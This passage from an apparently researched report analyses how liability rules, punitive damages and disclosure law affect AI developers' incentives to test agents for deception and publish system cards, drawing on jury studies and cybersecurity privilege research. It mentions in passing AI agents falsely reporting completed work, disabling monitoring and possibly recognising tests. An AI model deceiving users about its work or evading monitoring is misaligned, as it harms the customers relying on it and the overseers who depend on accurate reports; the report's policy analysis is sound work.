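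*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002) reports a later experiment in which mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the award varied with how the economic analysis was presented at trial, so a good defence lawyer might be able to reduce it. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi 2001) also found a penalty for risk analysis, but its almost 500 participants may have been the same people, so it is not clearly independent confirmation.

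### Bias or a different idea of justice

Viscusi attributes his result partly to hindsight. He argues that after an accident, jurors compare the small cost of repairing one car with a person's death, and forget that the company had to choose between repairing every car and accepting a small risk of death in each.

MacCoun, who studies how juries decide, accepts the result for the sake of argument but doubts the hindsight-bias explanation. Psychologists demonstrate hindsight bias by comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not. Everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew about the deaths, and Viscusi did not show that those who read about an analysis thought an accident had been more likely than the others did.

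Hastie and Viscusi tried to compare judgments made with and without knowledge of an accident, in an experiment about a railway that wanted to carry toxic chemicals on a hazardous mountain track. Of the participants asked before any accident, a third would have kept a safety regulator's ban in place. Of those told that an accident had happened, two-thirds voted to punish the railway. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999) disputed the study's case for changing the role of juries. Feigenson adds that the information given to the two groups also differed in other ways, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap.

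MacCoun's alternative is that jurors and economists disagree about what a company owes the people it endangers. Another of Viscusi's experiments fits this view. An airline declined to spend $2,000 on a faulty cargo door when the expected accident cost was $1,500. One version of the story had a 1-in-10 chance of losing $15,000 of property, and another had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would kill 290 people and cost $1.5 billion. The expected cost is the same in each:

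1/10 × $15,000 = 1/1,000,000 × $1,500,000,000 = $1,500

The airline was not even negligent under a strict economic test, yet 84% of participants across all versions voted for punitive damages. The share was 74% to 78% when only property was at risk and 95% to 96% when people died. Of the roughly 90 judges who also considered these cases, about 30% voted to punish overall, and 69% did so in the case with 290 deaths.

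Feigenson argues that jurors may expect a company to take every reasonably practicable precaution, not just those that save more than they cost. That view is defensible when the two sums are as close as $2,000 and $1,500. It is a weaker reason for making a company that calculated first pay more than one that made the same choice without calculating, a result Feigenson himself calls especially troubling.

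### What verdicts and vignettes can each prove

Short written cases probably exaggerate how readily juries punish. A study Feigenson cites found that in real trials in 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990, juries awarded punitive damages in 8.3% of the cases that claimants won. The comparison with 84% is rough, because many of the real cases had no evidence that the defendant knew of a danger. But real jurors also hear a defence, and judges can keep weak punitive claims from them.

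Discussion among jurors can raise punitive awards. In an experiment with more than 500 six-person mock juries, 83% of the punitive awards were higher than the median amount the jury's members had favoured before discussion. A survey of individuals, such as Viscusi's, may therefore underestimate what a jury would award once it decided to punish.

Verdicts, by contrast, come from real deliberations over full evidence. But the cases that reach a jury are not a representative sample, because a company that fears what its own files show can settle. Famous verdicts are even less typical, and judges later reduced or overturned the punitive awards against Ford, GM and Chrysler.

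ExxonMobil partly funded the research in the book that Feigenson reviewed, and at the time the company was fighting a huge punitive award over an oil spill. Feigenson declined to dismiss the findings over the funding and judged most of them sound, though he thought the conclusions in some chapters were harsher on juries than the data supported.

Neither kind of evidence closely matches the case of the bookkeeping agent that falsely reports that a tax return was filed. The companies in Viscusi's study let people burn to death, whereas the roofing company lost money. The lack of physical harm doesn't make punishment unlikely, because in the county data punitive awards were much more common in cases of financial harm than physical harm. But many of the financial cases involve deliberate wrongdoing such as fraud, which the roofing company would struggle to prove.

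### Measuring, pricing and failing to act

Viscusi's main experiment did not test whether jurors punish a company for measuring a risk, because even the company that did no analysis knew about the defect and the ten deaths a year. To isolate the effect of measurement, a researcher would have to compare a company that knew about the defect with one that sold the same car without ever looking for it. That comparison would be much closer to a developer's choice between running a pressure test and avoiding one.

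There is better evidence that jurors dislike companies putting a price on life, though the statistical support is modest. Jurors may object to weighing lives against money at all, or they may treat the calculation as proof that managers considered the victims and decided they were not worth the money.

Failure to act has the strongest support as the reason juries punish these companies. It is central to the Ford, GM and Chrysler cases. In the cargo-door experiment, most participants punished an airline for leaving a fault unrepaired, even when the repair would have cost more than the expected loss.

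A system card is more like Ford's crash-test results than the Pinto memo. It reports how a product behaved in a test and usually does not put a dollar value on the harm the product might do to people. On its own, it gives a claimant only the equivalent of the first part of the case against Ford. The claimant must still show that the developer had a cheap fix and that managers chose not to use it.

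The developer's other tests may supply that proof. Ford's successful trials of modified cars helped to show that it could have protected the tank. The bookkeeping developer might have tested a program that compares the agent's reports with its activity logs, and found that it caught most false reports. If the developer then left the program out to save money, that result would damage its defense more than the original finding of dishonesty. The same result would be some of its best evidence of care if it installed the program.

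A private spreadsheet could resemble the Pinto memo more closely. Suppose the developer wrote down that the log checker would cost less than the losses it prevented, then didn't buy it. The spreadsheet would be damaging because the developer's own figures would show that the checker was worth buying. A jury might still find the calculation less offensive than one about deaths, because it compares money only with money. A chatbot maker that weighed expected suicides against the cost of a delayed launch would be fully open to the objection that it traded lives for money.

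The card was published, unlike the documents in the car cases. Ford's managers knew about a risk that Gray did not, and the Jimenez family's lawyers centred their accusation on concealment. A developer that publishes its finding can answer that accusation, but Viscusi's results cannot show how much credit jurors would give it for candour, because he varied the company's analysis and not whether it had warned drivers.

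A Stanford Law School commentary expects a card to be of limited help to the defence. It discusses a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT practise law without a licence. OpenAI could argue that its card warned users of the model's limits, but the commentary anticipates the reply that "what matters is not what the company disclosed, but what the company built". It also argues that a detailed account of how OpenAI shapes its model's answers would undercut any claim to be a neutral channel for other people's content. These are predictions about arguments, not rulings, but they are consistent with the car cases, in which the claimants' strongest evidence concerned repairs the company could have made but did not.

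## What economic theory predicts about liability and testing

A developer decides whether to run a pressure test before anyone sues, so the decision depends on how it expects courts to treat the result. Economists usually assume that a company compares the expected cost of each option, including damages, and chooses the cheapest. This is a crude picture of how companies behave, but it shows which legal rules give developers a financial reason not to test.

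Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed whether liability gives people enough reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his finding that strict liability leads to the socially best amount of both learning and care, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. Strict liability works because the company pays for the test, the precautions and all the remaining harm, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the cheapest for society. The result assumes that the company cares only about average costs, can pay any judgment, and is held liable for all the harm it causes.

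### One AI agent under four rules

Suppose a new AI agent has a 0.2 probability of being dangerously deceptive, in which case it will cause $100m of harm. A $2m test reveals for certain whether it is. A $30m fix reduces the harm to $40m. Releasing the agent is worth more to the developer than any of the costs below, so the developer will release it whatever the test shows.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, whatever it knew:

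no test = 0.2 × $100m = $20m

test = $2m + 0.2 × ($30m + $40m) = $16m

The developer tests. If the result is bad, it buys the fix, because $70m is less than $100m.

If the developer instead pays only for harm from dangers it actually knew about, testing still costs it $16m, but not testing costs it nothing. It therefore doesn't test, and its customers bear the expected loss of $20m.

A third possibility is that the developer pays ordinary damages for an unknown danger and triple damages for a known one:

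test = $2m + 0.2 × ($30m + 3 × $40m) = $32m

Skipping testing still costs $20m, so the developer again skips it. The penalty was meant for companies that disregard danger, but it has made testing $12m more expensive.

Finally, suppose courts keep the triple damages but treat wilful blindness as knowledge, and count skipping this test as wilful blindness. Not testing then costs 0.2 × 3 × $100m = $60m, so the developer tests.

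The table adds a case in which the $30m fix removes all the harm.

| Rule | Cost without a test | Cost with a test, partial fix | Cost with a test, complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20m | $16m | $8m |
| Liability only for known dangers | $0 | $16m | $8m |
| Triple damages for known dangers | $20m | $32m | $8m |
| Triple damages, with wilful blindness treated as knowledge | $60m | $32m | $8m |

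The wilful-blindness rule in this example is stricter than the US Supreme Court's version, under which a 20% chance of danger would not normally count as highly probable. Claimants may also fail to prove that a developer skipped the test deliberately. If they prove this with probability *w*, not testing has an expected cost of $20m + *w* × $40m, so the developer tests only if *w* is above 30%.

### Why a partial fix makes knowledge expensive

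Triple damages do not deter testing when the fix is complete, because no harm remains to be tripled. When the fix is partial, the developer pays the extra penalty on whatever harm the fix leaves. If *m* is the multiple of ordinary damages that a court awards for a known danger, and *R* is the remaining harm in millions of dollars, the developer tests when:

2 + 0.2 × (30 + *m* × *R*) < 20, or *m* × *R* < 60

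With triple damages, the developer will run the test only if the fix would remove more than 80% of the harm. If the fix would leave $40m of harm, any damages multiple above 1.5 will deter the developer from testing.

Most remedies for deception work only partly, but how well they work makes a large difference to the developer's costs. When Ren and colleagues instructed models to be honest, most of the lying remained. In Apollo Research and OpenAI's study, training cut one model's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. If harm fell in the same proportion, only about $3m would remain, and testing would cost the developer about $10m even with triple damages. But the model may have recognised the tests, so a developer could not safely rely on that reduction.

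The example also assumes that courts punish a developer that bought the fix, but a serious attempt to reduce the danger is evidence against recklessness. If *r* is the probability that a court awards triple damages despite the fix, testing costs $16m + *r* × $16m, and the developer tests as long as *r* is below 25%. The 8.3% rate of punitive awards in the American county data is well below that, although the comparison is rough. Punitive damages therefore threaten testing mainly when courts treat a bad test result as recklessness without considering what the developer did about it.

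### Negligence and the duty to test

Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care pays no damages for harm that still occurs. If courts consider the $2m test part of reasonable care, a developer that skips it faces an expected $20m in damages. A developer that tests pays $2m, plus $30m for the fix in a fifth of cases, for an average of $8m. The developer therefore tests, and it owes no damages if the results show that some danger remains.

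The result reverses if courts ask only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it already knew. A developer that hasn't tested its agent has no specific reason to pay for a fix, so staying ignorant doesn't expose it to liability. The choice between these versions of negligence affects testing more than the choice between strict liability and negligence.

A negligence rule can also encourage too much testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that the rule gives companies an excessive incentive to seek information, because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether. Suppose courts required the fix for every dangerous agent, whether or not the developer had tested it. Knowing the test result would save the developer $14m but save society only $6m, because customers would still suffer the remaining $40m of harm in a fifth of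 cases. The developer would therefore pay $10m for a test worth only $6m to society. Excessive testing is a minor worry for cheap pressure tests, but it could matter for lengthy studies of real customers.

These calculations all assume that the developer knows of a danger to test for. Teitelbaum and co-authors study cases in which people don't know that a product can cause a particular injury. They argue that negligence then has an important advantage over strict liability, because a standard of due care spreads awareness of the updated risk. If a court ruled that a bookkeeping agent's developer should have tested for false reports of completed work, other developers would learn what to look for, whereas they would learn much less from a bare order to pay damages.

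### Tests that create the claimant's case

Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) describes a situation close to the rule under which ignorance carries no penalty. People who fall ill after exposure to a chemical must usually prove that it caused their illness, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do the necessary research. If the manufacturer doesn't do it, injured people may have no case. Wagner argues that the law therefore rewards manufacturers for remaining ignorant of their products' long-term effects.

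Harm from a deceptive agent can be easier to trace than harm from a toxic chemical. The roofing company whose agent falsely reported a tax filing can compare the agent's report with the tax authority's records, so it can prove causation without the developer's test. Wagner's argument applies better to slow or diffuse harm, such as an agent that gives thousands of customers slightly misleading financial advice. Individual customers might not notice, and only the developer could detect the pattern.

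Undetected harm weakens every rule in the example. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, notes that liability gives weaker incentives to the extent that injurers might escape suit. If claimants recover only a share *s* of the harm, then under strict liability not testing costs the developer *s* × $20m, while testing and fixing costs $8m + *s* × $8m. The developer tests only if claimants recover more than two-thirds of the harm, a condition that is hard to meet when the product hides its own failures.

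One remedy is to multiply damages for all harm. If claimants recover half the harm, doubling every award restores the original costs of $20m without testing and $16m with it, so the developer tests. If courts double only the awards for known dangers, testing still costs $16m but not testing costs $10m, so the developer does not test. Higher damages can correct for undetected harm, but not if developers can avoid them by staying ignorant of the danger. In the 2011 article, Shavell proposes a tax to make up for missing lawsuits, with liability still applied in full. To set the tax, the state would have to estimate the expected harm, which would be hard to do for a new AI agent without tests.

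A test can also help claimants win. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) analyses companies that monitor their employees for crime. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to detect those that still occur. If the second effect is large enough, a company that is liable for every detected crime may do better by monitoring less.

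Liability can discourage a pressure test in the same way even without punitive damages. Suppose claimants would recover damages for three-quarters of the harm whether or not the developer tested. The developer would test, because testing would cost it $14m and not testing would cost $15m. But if claimants could use the test records to recover damages for all the harm, testing would cost $16m and the developer would skip it. As with triple damages, the developer is deterred by the added liability for harm that remains after the fix.

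### Deciding whether to publish

A developer that has tested its product must still decide whether to publish the results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models both this decision and the earlier decision to test. Each firm in the model sells a different product of unknown risk and can pay to learn how dangerous it is. It must reveal what it learns if disclosure is mandatory, but can hide bad results if disclosure is voluntary. When disclosure is voluntary, customers cannot tell whether a silent firm found a problem or never tested. This protects silent firms, so firms test more than they would under mandatory disclosure.

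The running example can show how large this effect might be. Suppose developers face no liability, and customers will pay a dollar less for every dollar of harm they expect. Also suppose that half of all developers find testing too expensive, and the other half can test for $2m.

Under mandatory disclosure, customers know that a silent developer has not tested, so they expect $20m of harm. A developer that tests pays $16m on average in testing, repairs and lost revenue, and so gains $4m by testing. Under voluntary disclosure, the silent developers include those that tested and found a danger:

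expected harm from a silent developer = (0.5 × $20m + 0.1 × $100m) ÷ 0.6 ≈ $33m

A developer that doesn't test therefore loses $33m of revenue. One that tests spends $2m and loses the $33m only if the result is bad, so its average cost is about $9m. It gains about $25m by testing, six times as much as under mandatory disclosure.

These extra tests do little for the customers of dangerous products. After a bad result, staying silent costs the developer $33m, while fixing the agent and disclosing the remaining danger costs $70m. The developer therefore hides the result and doesn't fix the agent. Mandatory disclosure would have led it to fix the agent. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Under voluntary disclosure, more firms find and announce good news, which helps customers choose safe products. That is a weaker argument for voluntary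 disclosure when testing is mainly meant to find and repair dangerous products.

The conclusions are essentially the same under negligence, because firms take enough care to avoid liability and customers still bear the remaining losses. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, since customers who will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk. Contracts that cap a software vendor's liability undermine that result, so a business customer would still want to see the system card.

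Extra damages for known dangers give the developer another reason to stay silent. Suppose it has tested, found the danger and bought the fix, and that courts triple the damages only if claimants can show it knew. If it published the finding, it pays $120m. If it didn't, it pays $40m unless claimants obtain the result in discovery. If the chance of that is 10%, silence saves it an average of $72m. Before testing, the expected cost of a secret test is $17.6m, compared with $20m for not testing, so the developer tests and keeps the result to itself.

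A heavier penalty for concealment may deter testing. At a 20% chance of discovery, a secret test would cost an expected $19.2m, and the developer would still run it. Fivefold damages for a hidden result would raise that cost to $22.4m, and the developer would not test. Reducing damages for developers who publish their results is more effective in this model. If courts awarded ordinary damages for a published danger and triple damages for a hidden one, the developer would test, publish and buy the fix for an expected $16m.

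| Rule | Effect on testing | Effect on publishing a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with full compensation | Encourages it | Little effect |
| Triple damages for known dangers | Discourages it when the fix is partial | Discourages it if the result might stay hidden |
| Wilful blindness treated as knowledge | Encourages it | No direct effect |
| Extra damages for hiding a result | Discourages it | Encourages it |
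| Ordinary damages if published, triple if hidden | Encourages it | Encourages it |
| Mandatory disclosure | Discourages it, except under strict liability | Requires it |

### Rewards for good results

Customers may pay more for an agent that has passed a credible test. In the triple-damages example, the developer has an 80% chance of a clean result, so testing would be worthwhile if that result brought in more than $15m in extra sales. But *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that a safe firm will sometimes signal its safety instead of disclosing it directly. It also finds that the incentive to disclose is weaker when even a small fraction of customers always buy as if the product were very safe.

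Insurers could reward testing more directly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) urges insurers to require performance evaluations of AI agents and to use the scores in setting premiums. The lead author works for an AI insurance company with an interest in this market, but the proposal would give a developer a financial reason to test even if its customers never read a system card.

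Insurance can also discourage testing. An untested developer in the strict-liability example could insure against all the harm for a fair premium of $20m. A developer that tested would pay $2m in total if the result was clean and $72m if it was bad. Testing has a lower average cost, but a cautious owner might prefer the certain $20m. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this uncertainty classification risk, and they show that it can give information a negative value for a risk-averse company, even if the test is free. This risk should matter more to a small start-up than to a large developer that can absorb a $72m loss.

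Regulators can also reward evidence through licences. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that charges AI providers a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on how their models perform in tests. The scheme is meant to let a provider expect a profit if it meets the standard, but not expect to recover its fee if it doesn't. The paper proves that this is possible only if every random mixture of failing results also counts as a failure.

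Standards with several parts can violate this condition. For example, a standard might allow an agent to lie in at most 10% of cases under threats and at most 10% under offers of reward. If one agent lies in 16% of cases under threats and never under offers of reward, and another does the reverse, both fail. But a provider that sends each customer to one of the two at random would record 8% on both measures and pass. The economic model concerns market entry, not damages, and in its basic form providers already know how their systems perform. It is therefore more useful for designing a reliable reward for good results than for predicting whether a developer will look for bad ones.

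### Developers that cannot pay

Damages cannot deter a company beyond what it can pay. In the strict-liability example, a developer with only $50m in assets would lose $10m on average if it didn't test, because there is a one-in-five chance that the agent is dangerous and bankrupts it. Testing would raise the average loss to $11.6m, because the developer would pay $2m for the test when the agent was safe and would still go bankrupt when it was dangerous. Strict liability leads a developer to test only if it has more than $80m in assets. With triple damages and wilful blindness treated as knowledge, the developer needs more than $160m, so the rule that appears to punish ignorance most severely may have no effect on smaller companies.

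Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can correct this distortion if insurers monitor their clients or set premiums according to risk. Trout also identifies pressures unrelated to liability, including a race for market share and safety research that benefits a developer's rivals. Polinsky and Shavell exclude such spillovers from their model by assuming that each firm makes a different product. AI developers sell similar systems, so a published test may reveal something about a competitor's product while the developer that published it bears most of the legal risk.

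The example also rules out withholding the agent. If release were worth less than $90m, a developer facing triple damages would test the agent and withhold it if the result was bad. The penalty would then keep dangerous agents off the market without discouraging testing. The problem is greatest for the most profitable models, which are also likely to have the most customers.

### Tests that developers need anyway

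Developers also test to build a better product. Engineers who want an agent to report its failures must measure how often it hides them. If the test improves the agent enough to earn the developer more than $12m, the developer will test even with triple damages for known dangers. After a bad result, the developer knows about the danger and must choose between fixing the agent, which costs $150m including damages, and leaving it alone, which costs $300m. The penalty therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to fix the agent.

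The incentive to avoid knowledge may then shift to the second test. A developer that has added a fix can retest the agent to see how much danger remains, but the results might prove that the developer knew the fix was incomplete. If a court would otherwise accept that the developer believed the fix had worked, avoiding that proof would save it $80m in the example. Rules that punish knowledge may therefore have little effect on the tests engineers use to find problems, but a much larger effect on the tests that would show whether the fixes worked.

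## Whether developers have in fact tested or published less

A chilling effect occurs when companies test or publish less because they fear opponents will use the results against them. It is hard to observe because a test that nobody ran leaves no record, and a company that drops a test can usually give other reasons. There appears to be no published survey of AI developers or evaluators on whether fear of lawsuits has changed what they test. The evidence consists of lawyers' advice, experts' opinions, changes in what developers publish, and research on other industries. It shows fairly clearly that fear of litigation changes what companies write down, but it is much weaker on whether AI developers run fewer tests.

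### What lawyers and experts expect

Eichen and colleagues call red teaming essential but write that companies have a "countervailing disincentive" to document it if the records could become a liability. They advise companies to use two teams. One tests the product for ordinary business reasons. The other, ideally under outside lawyers, looks for legal risks, and the company claims privilege over that team's work. They base this arrangement on the retailer Target, which ran two parallel investigations after a data breach and kept the lawyers' investigation out of discovery.

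If the developer of the bookkeeping agent followed this advice, its business team might test how often the agent completes a tax filing, while its legal team tested whether the agent lies about failures. Eichen and colleagues recommend giving the legal team's findings only to employees who deal with the legal risks, and keeping that group as small as possible. The engineer assigned to fix the fault could probably read the report, but the employees designing the next version might never learn of it.

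Their advice on publication conflicts more directly with publishing system cards. They write that it is safest to disclose nothing from the red teaming to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and high-level. Even a summary could lead a court to order the company to hand over the rest. This concern applies mainly to tests run through a company's lawyers, since a developer that never claimed privilege over a test has no privilege to lose. The advice also comes from lawyers who recommend hiring outside lawyers. It doesn't show how many developers have followed it.

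Law firms also sell the tests themselves. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), a marketing paper, describes tests that the firm's lawyers ran on AI tools for Fortune 100 and 500 companies. The firm reports that many organisations now ask how and when to run such tests, rather than whether to run them. It attributes weak testing to high costs, small budgets and product teams that involve lawyers late, hoping that a nearly finished project will be hard to stop. It does not mention fear of creating evidence, which a firm that sells tests has little reason to advertise, but the causes it lists could reduce testing even if nobody sued.

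Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what protects a developer, evaluator or government body that discloses a risk scenario before anyone has a remedy. Without protection from legal or reputational consequences, they write, such actors "may have strong reasons to suppress information". They give no example of anyone acting on this incentive. The workshop was also mainly about catastrophic misuse, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, where participants saw a separate reason for secrecy, because detailed disclosures could help attackers. That reason hardly applies to publishing how often a model hides failures, since criminals could do little with that information.

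### The limit that xAI removed

xAI's December 2025 framework set a maximum lying rate of 50% on MASK. It also required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. xAI planned to add more thresholds.

xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 contains neither condition, and the company gives no reason for removing them. It now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, after considering evaluations, safeguards and margins of safety. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The December framework named the benchmarks xAI might use for each kind of risk, whereas the June framework refers only to sets of public and internal benchmarks.

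The change makes it harder to show that xAI has broken its own rules. Outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the old limit, but they cannot easily prove that a company misjudged what was acceptable. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so exceeding a numerical limit now carries a legal risk that it did not carry when xAI first adopted one. Avoiding that risk is a possible motive for the change, but the timing does not fit well, because two days before the law took effect, xAI repeated the limit in a framework it wrote to comply with the law.

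Another possible explanation is that xAI was aligning its framework with European rules. The June version adopts the terminology of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and is organised around the code's four main risks. This explains the rewrite better than it explains the missing numbers, because the code asks developers to define measurable levels of risk. xAI may also have concluded that MASK was a poor measure, since within weeks it was using its own rectified version. The biology and chemistry limit disappeared too, so a specific worry about evidence of deception is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

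xAI did not need to remove the limit to release its next models, and it did not stop testing them. Grok 4.20 had already scored well under the limit. In June, the company still listed deception among the tendencies it measures, and it published dishonesty rates for Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. The removal is therefore evidence of a weaker public commitment, not of less testing.

xAI's drafts and internal messages would be the best evidence of its reasons. A comparison with other developers that follow the European code would also help. If most of them kept numerical limits, the code would be a poor explanation. If the developers facing the most lawsuits were the ones that dropped their limits, fear of litigation would become more plausible.

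### Late cards, missing cards and falling transparency scores

Several developers have released models before publishing a system card, or without ever publishing one.

| Model | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
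| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Six days |

Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. These explanations are convenient for the companies, but competition could produce the same delays, because a developer racing a rival can release a model as soon as it works and leave the paperwork until later.

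Publishing late is also a poor defence against a lawsuit. A claimant could not use the publication date to show what the developer knew at release, but the developer's files would still show when it ran the tests. A developer worried mainly about evidence would do better to leave the result out of the card. Four of the five releases came before the private suits over GPT-4o in November 2025 and long before Florida's complaint. Those cases cannot have caused the earlier delays, although the developers may have expected some kind of litigation.

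A broader measure, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The fall is consistent with a chilling effect, but the last two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had revised the indicators and changed the group of companies. Most of the indicators also have little to do with deception. For example, a developer would score lower if it hid its training data for fear of copyright suits or to protect a trade secret.

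The differences between companies are more informative than the average. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, although both are American companies that claimants can sue. Liability may affect them differently, because IBM sells mainly to businesses while xAI also runs a chatbot for the public. But IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal under American liability law.

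Researchers could look for a legal cause by splitting the index by subject and using the same indicators every year. If developers disclosed less because they feared that test results would be used to prove what they knew, disclosure of test results should have fallen more than disclosure of energy use or computing power. If competition were the cause, the disclosures most useful to rivals should have fallen most.

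### The unfavourable findings that developers still publish

If lawsuits that quote developers' publications deter candour, developers should publish fewer unfavourable findings after those suits begin. So far, they have not stopped publishing them. Months after Florida quoted the GPT-4 report against OpenAI, the company disclosed that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models were harder to supervise. In July, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 had falsely claimed to have done work.

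These publications count against the strongest version of the chilling argument, in which developers stop publishing bad news once claimants begin to quote it. They don't rule out a partial effect, because outsiders don't know which results the companies left out. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it may have judged that further secrecy would harm it more than disclosure. xAI left the false-claims test off its list for Grok 4.6, but embarrassment is not an obvious reason, because Grok 4.5 had beaten its rivals on that test.

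A regulator could learn much more by asking each developer for a dated list of the pressure tests it planned, ran, cancelled and published. Retests after a repair would be the most revealing, because developers have the strongest legal reason to avoid them. If a developer cut retests for deception while expanding its tests of coding ability, a general shortage of money or time would be unlikely to explain the cut.

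### How lawyers changed investigations of cyberattacks

The best evidence that liability affects what companies record comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After a cyberattack, a company often hires a lawyer, who then hires the investigators so that the company can claim privilege over their work.

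None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When lawyers allowed a report, they commonly edited it, and one lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs.

The strongest sign that litigation caused this behaviour is that two lawyers described a drop in written reports after a court ruling. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigators' report on a 2019 data breach, because the bank had commissioned it for business as well as legal reasons. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases had produced written reports before the ruling and at least 75% produced none afterwards. The other had received no reports since.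 Their recollections may not be exact, but both gave the ruling as the reason.

Lawsuits after data breaches have also increased dramatically since 2020, the year of the ruling, according to *Privilege Under Pressure* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm suggests that the cause may be a California privacy law that lets claimants seek $100 to $750 per affected resident. Under that law alone, a breach affecting 100,000 Californians could cost a company between $10 million and $75 million in damages. Lawyers may have stopped asking for reports because courts became more likely to order their release, because disclosure could now cost companies more, or both. Lawyers would be afraid of litigation in either case, but a stronger privilege could fix only the first problem.

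Commercial habits may also contribute. Some interviewees thought that law firms specialising in breaches exaggerated the importance of privilege to keep control of the work. In *Lessons Lost*, a conference presentation from the same project, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) ask whether insurers should update procedures introduced for thefts of personal data, when the risk of litigation was high. Most claims now come from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and the risk of litigation is lower. Some lawyers may still be following a routine from when that risk was higher.

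One way to separate fear from routine is to compare breaches likely to lead to lawsuits with breaches that are not. One lawyer described making this distinction, and would ask for a full report only if nobody's personal information had been stolen and the company had nobody to notify. A researcher with insurers' records could check whether other lawyers do the same. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or prove what causes it.

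### Bad findings are the first to go unwritten

Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when a company had been attacked despite strong security than when its security was poor, and one explained that some findings were too bad to put in writing. This makes the surviving record misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose investigators examine 100 attacks and find serious failings in 40 of them. If lawyers allow reports in 70% of the good cases and 20% of the bad ones, there will be 42 favourable reports and 8 unfavourable ones. Someone who read all 50 would conclude that 16% of the companies had serious failings, when 40% did. System cards would be misleading in the same way if developers published their better results more often than their worse ones.

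Lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. One worried that investigators would list nine improvements, the company would make three, and a later attack would exploit one of the other six. Investigators complained that without a written recommendation, technical staff found it harder to persuade managers to pay for better security. If an engineer in the bookkeeping example recommended the log checker only aloud, the roofing company would lose its best evidence that managers had rejected a cheap precaution, and the engineer would have nothing in writing to show the executive who controlled the budget.

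Trout and colleagues expect AI companies to hide the findings of investigations into harmful incidents for the same reason, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, so it does not independently confirm that AI developers do this.

### Security tests before an attack

A pressure test takes place before anyone suffers harm, so it resembles a routine security assessment more than an investigation after an attack. The evidence of a chilling effect is weaker for assessments than for investigations. Most of the lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that privilege was unlikely to protect assessments, and several tried to keep damaging language out of the reports. They objected to red labels and "high-risk" warnings, and one told the testers to leave a particularly bad report as a draft. But most interviewees thought the danger that companies would avoid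 assessments altogether was more theoretical than real, because the benefit of preventing an attack greatly outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers disagreed and worried that clients would test less or be less frank.

If AI developers behave similarly, they will keep testing but describe the results more mildly. But the comparison may understate the problem, because a developer has less to gain from testing unless honesty helps sell the product or engineers need the results to improve it. A company that closes a hole in its own network protects itself, while a developer that finds its agent lying mainly protects its customers. Schwarcz and colleagues also did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who might know about tests that a company considered but never commissioned.

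### Environmental audits

In the 1990s, many American states tried to remove a similar fear. Companies were checking their own compliance with pollution rules through environmental audits, and they complained that regulators and claimants could use the audits as evidence against them. In 1993, Oregon passed the first law making such audits privileged, and more than 20 states eventually offered privilege, reduced penalties for violations that companies reported themselves, or both. If fear had been suppressing audits, companies in those states should have begun to audit more.

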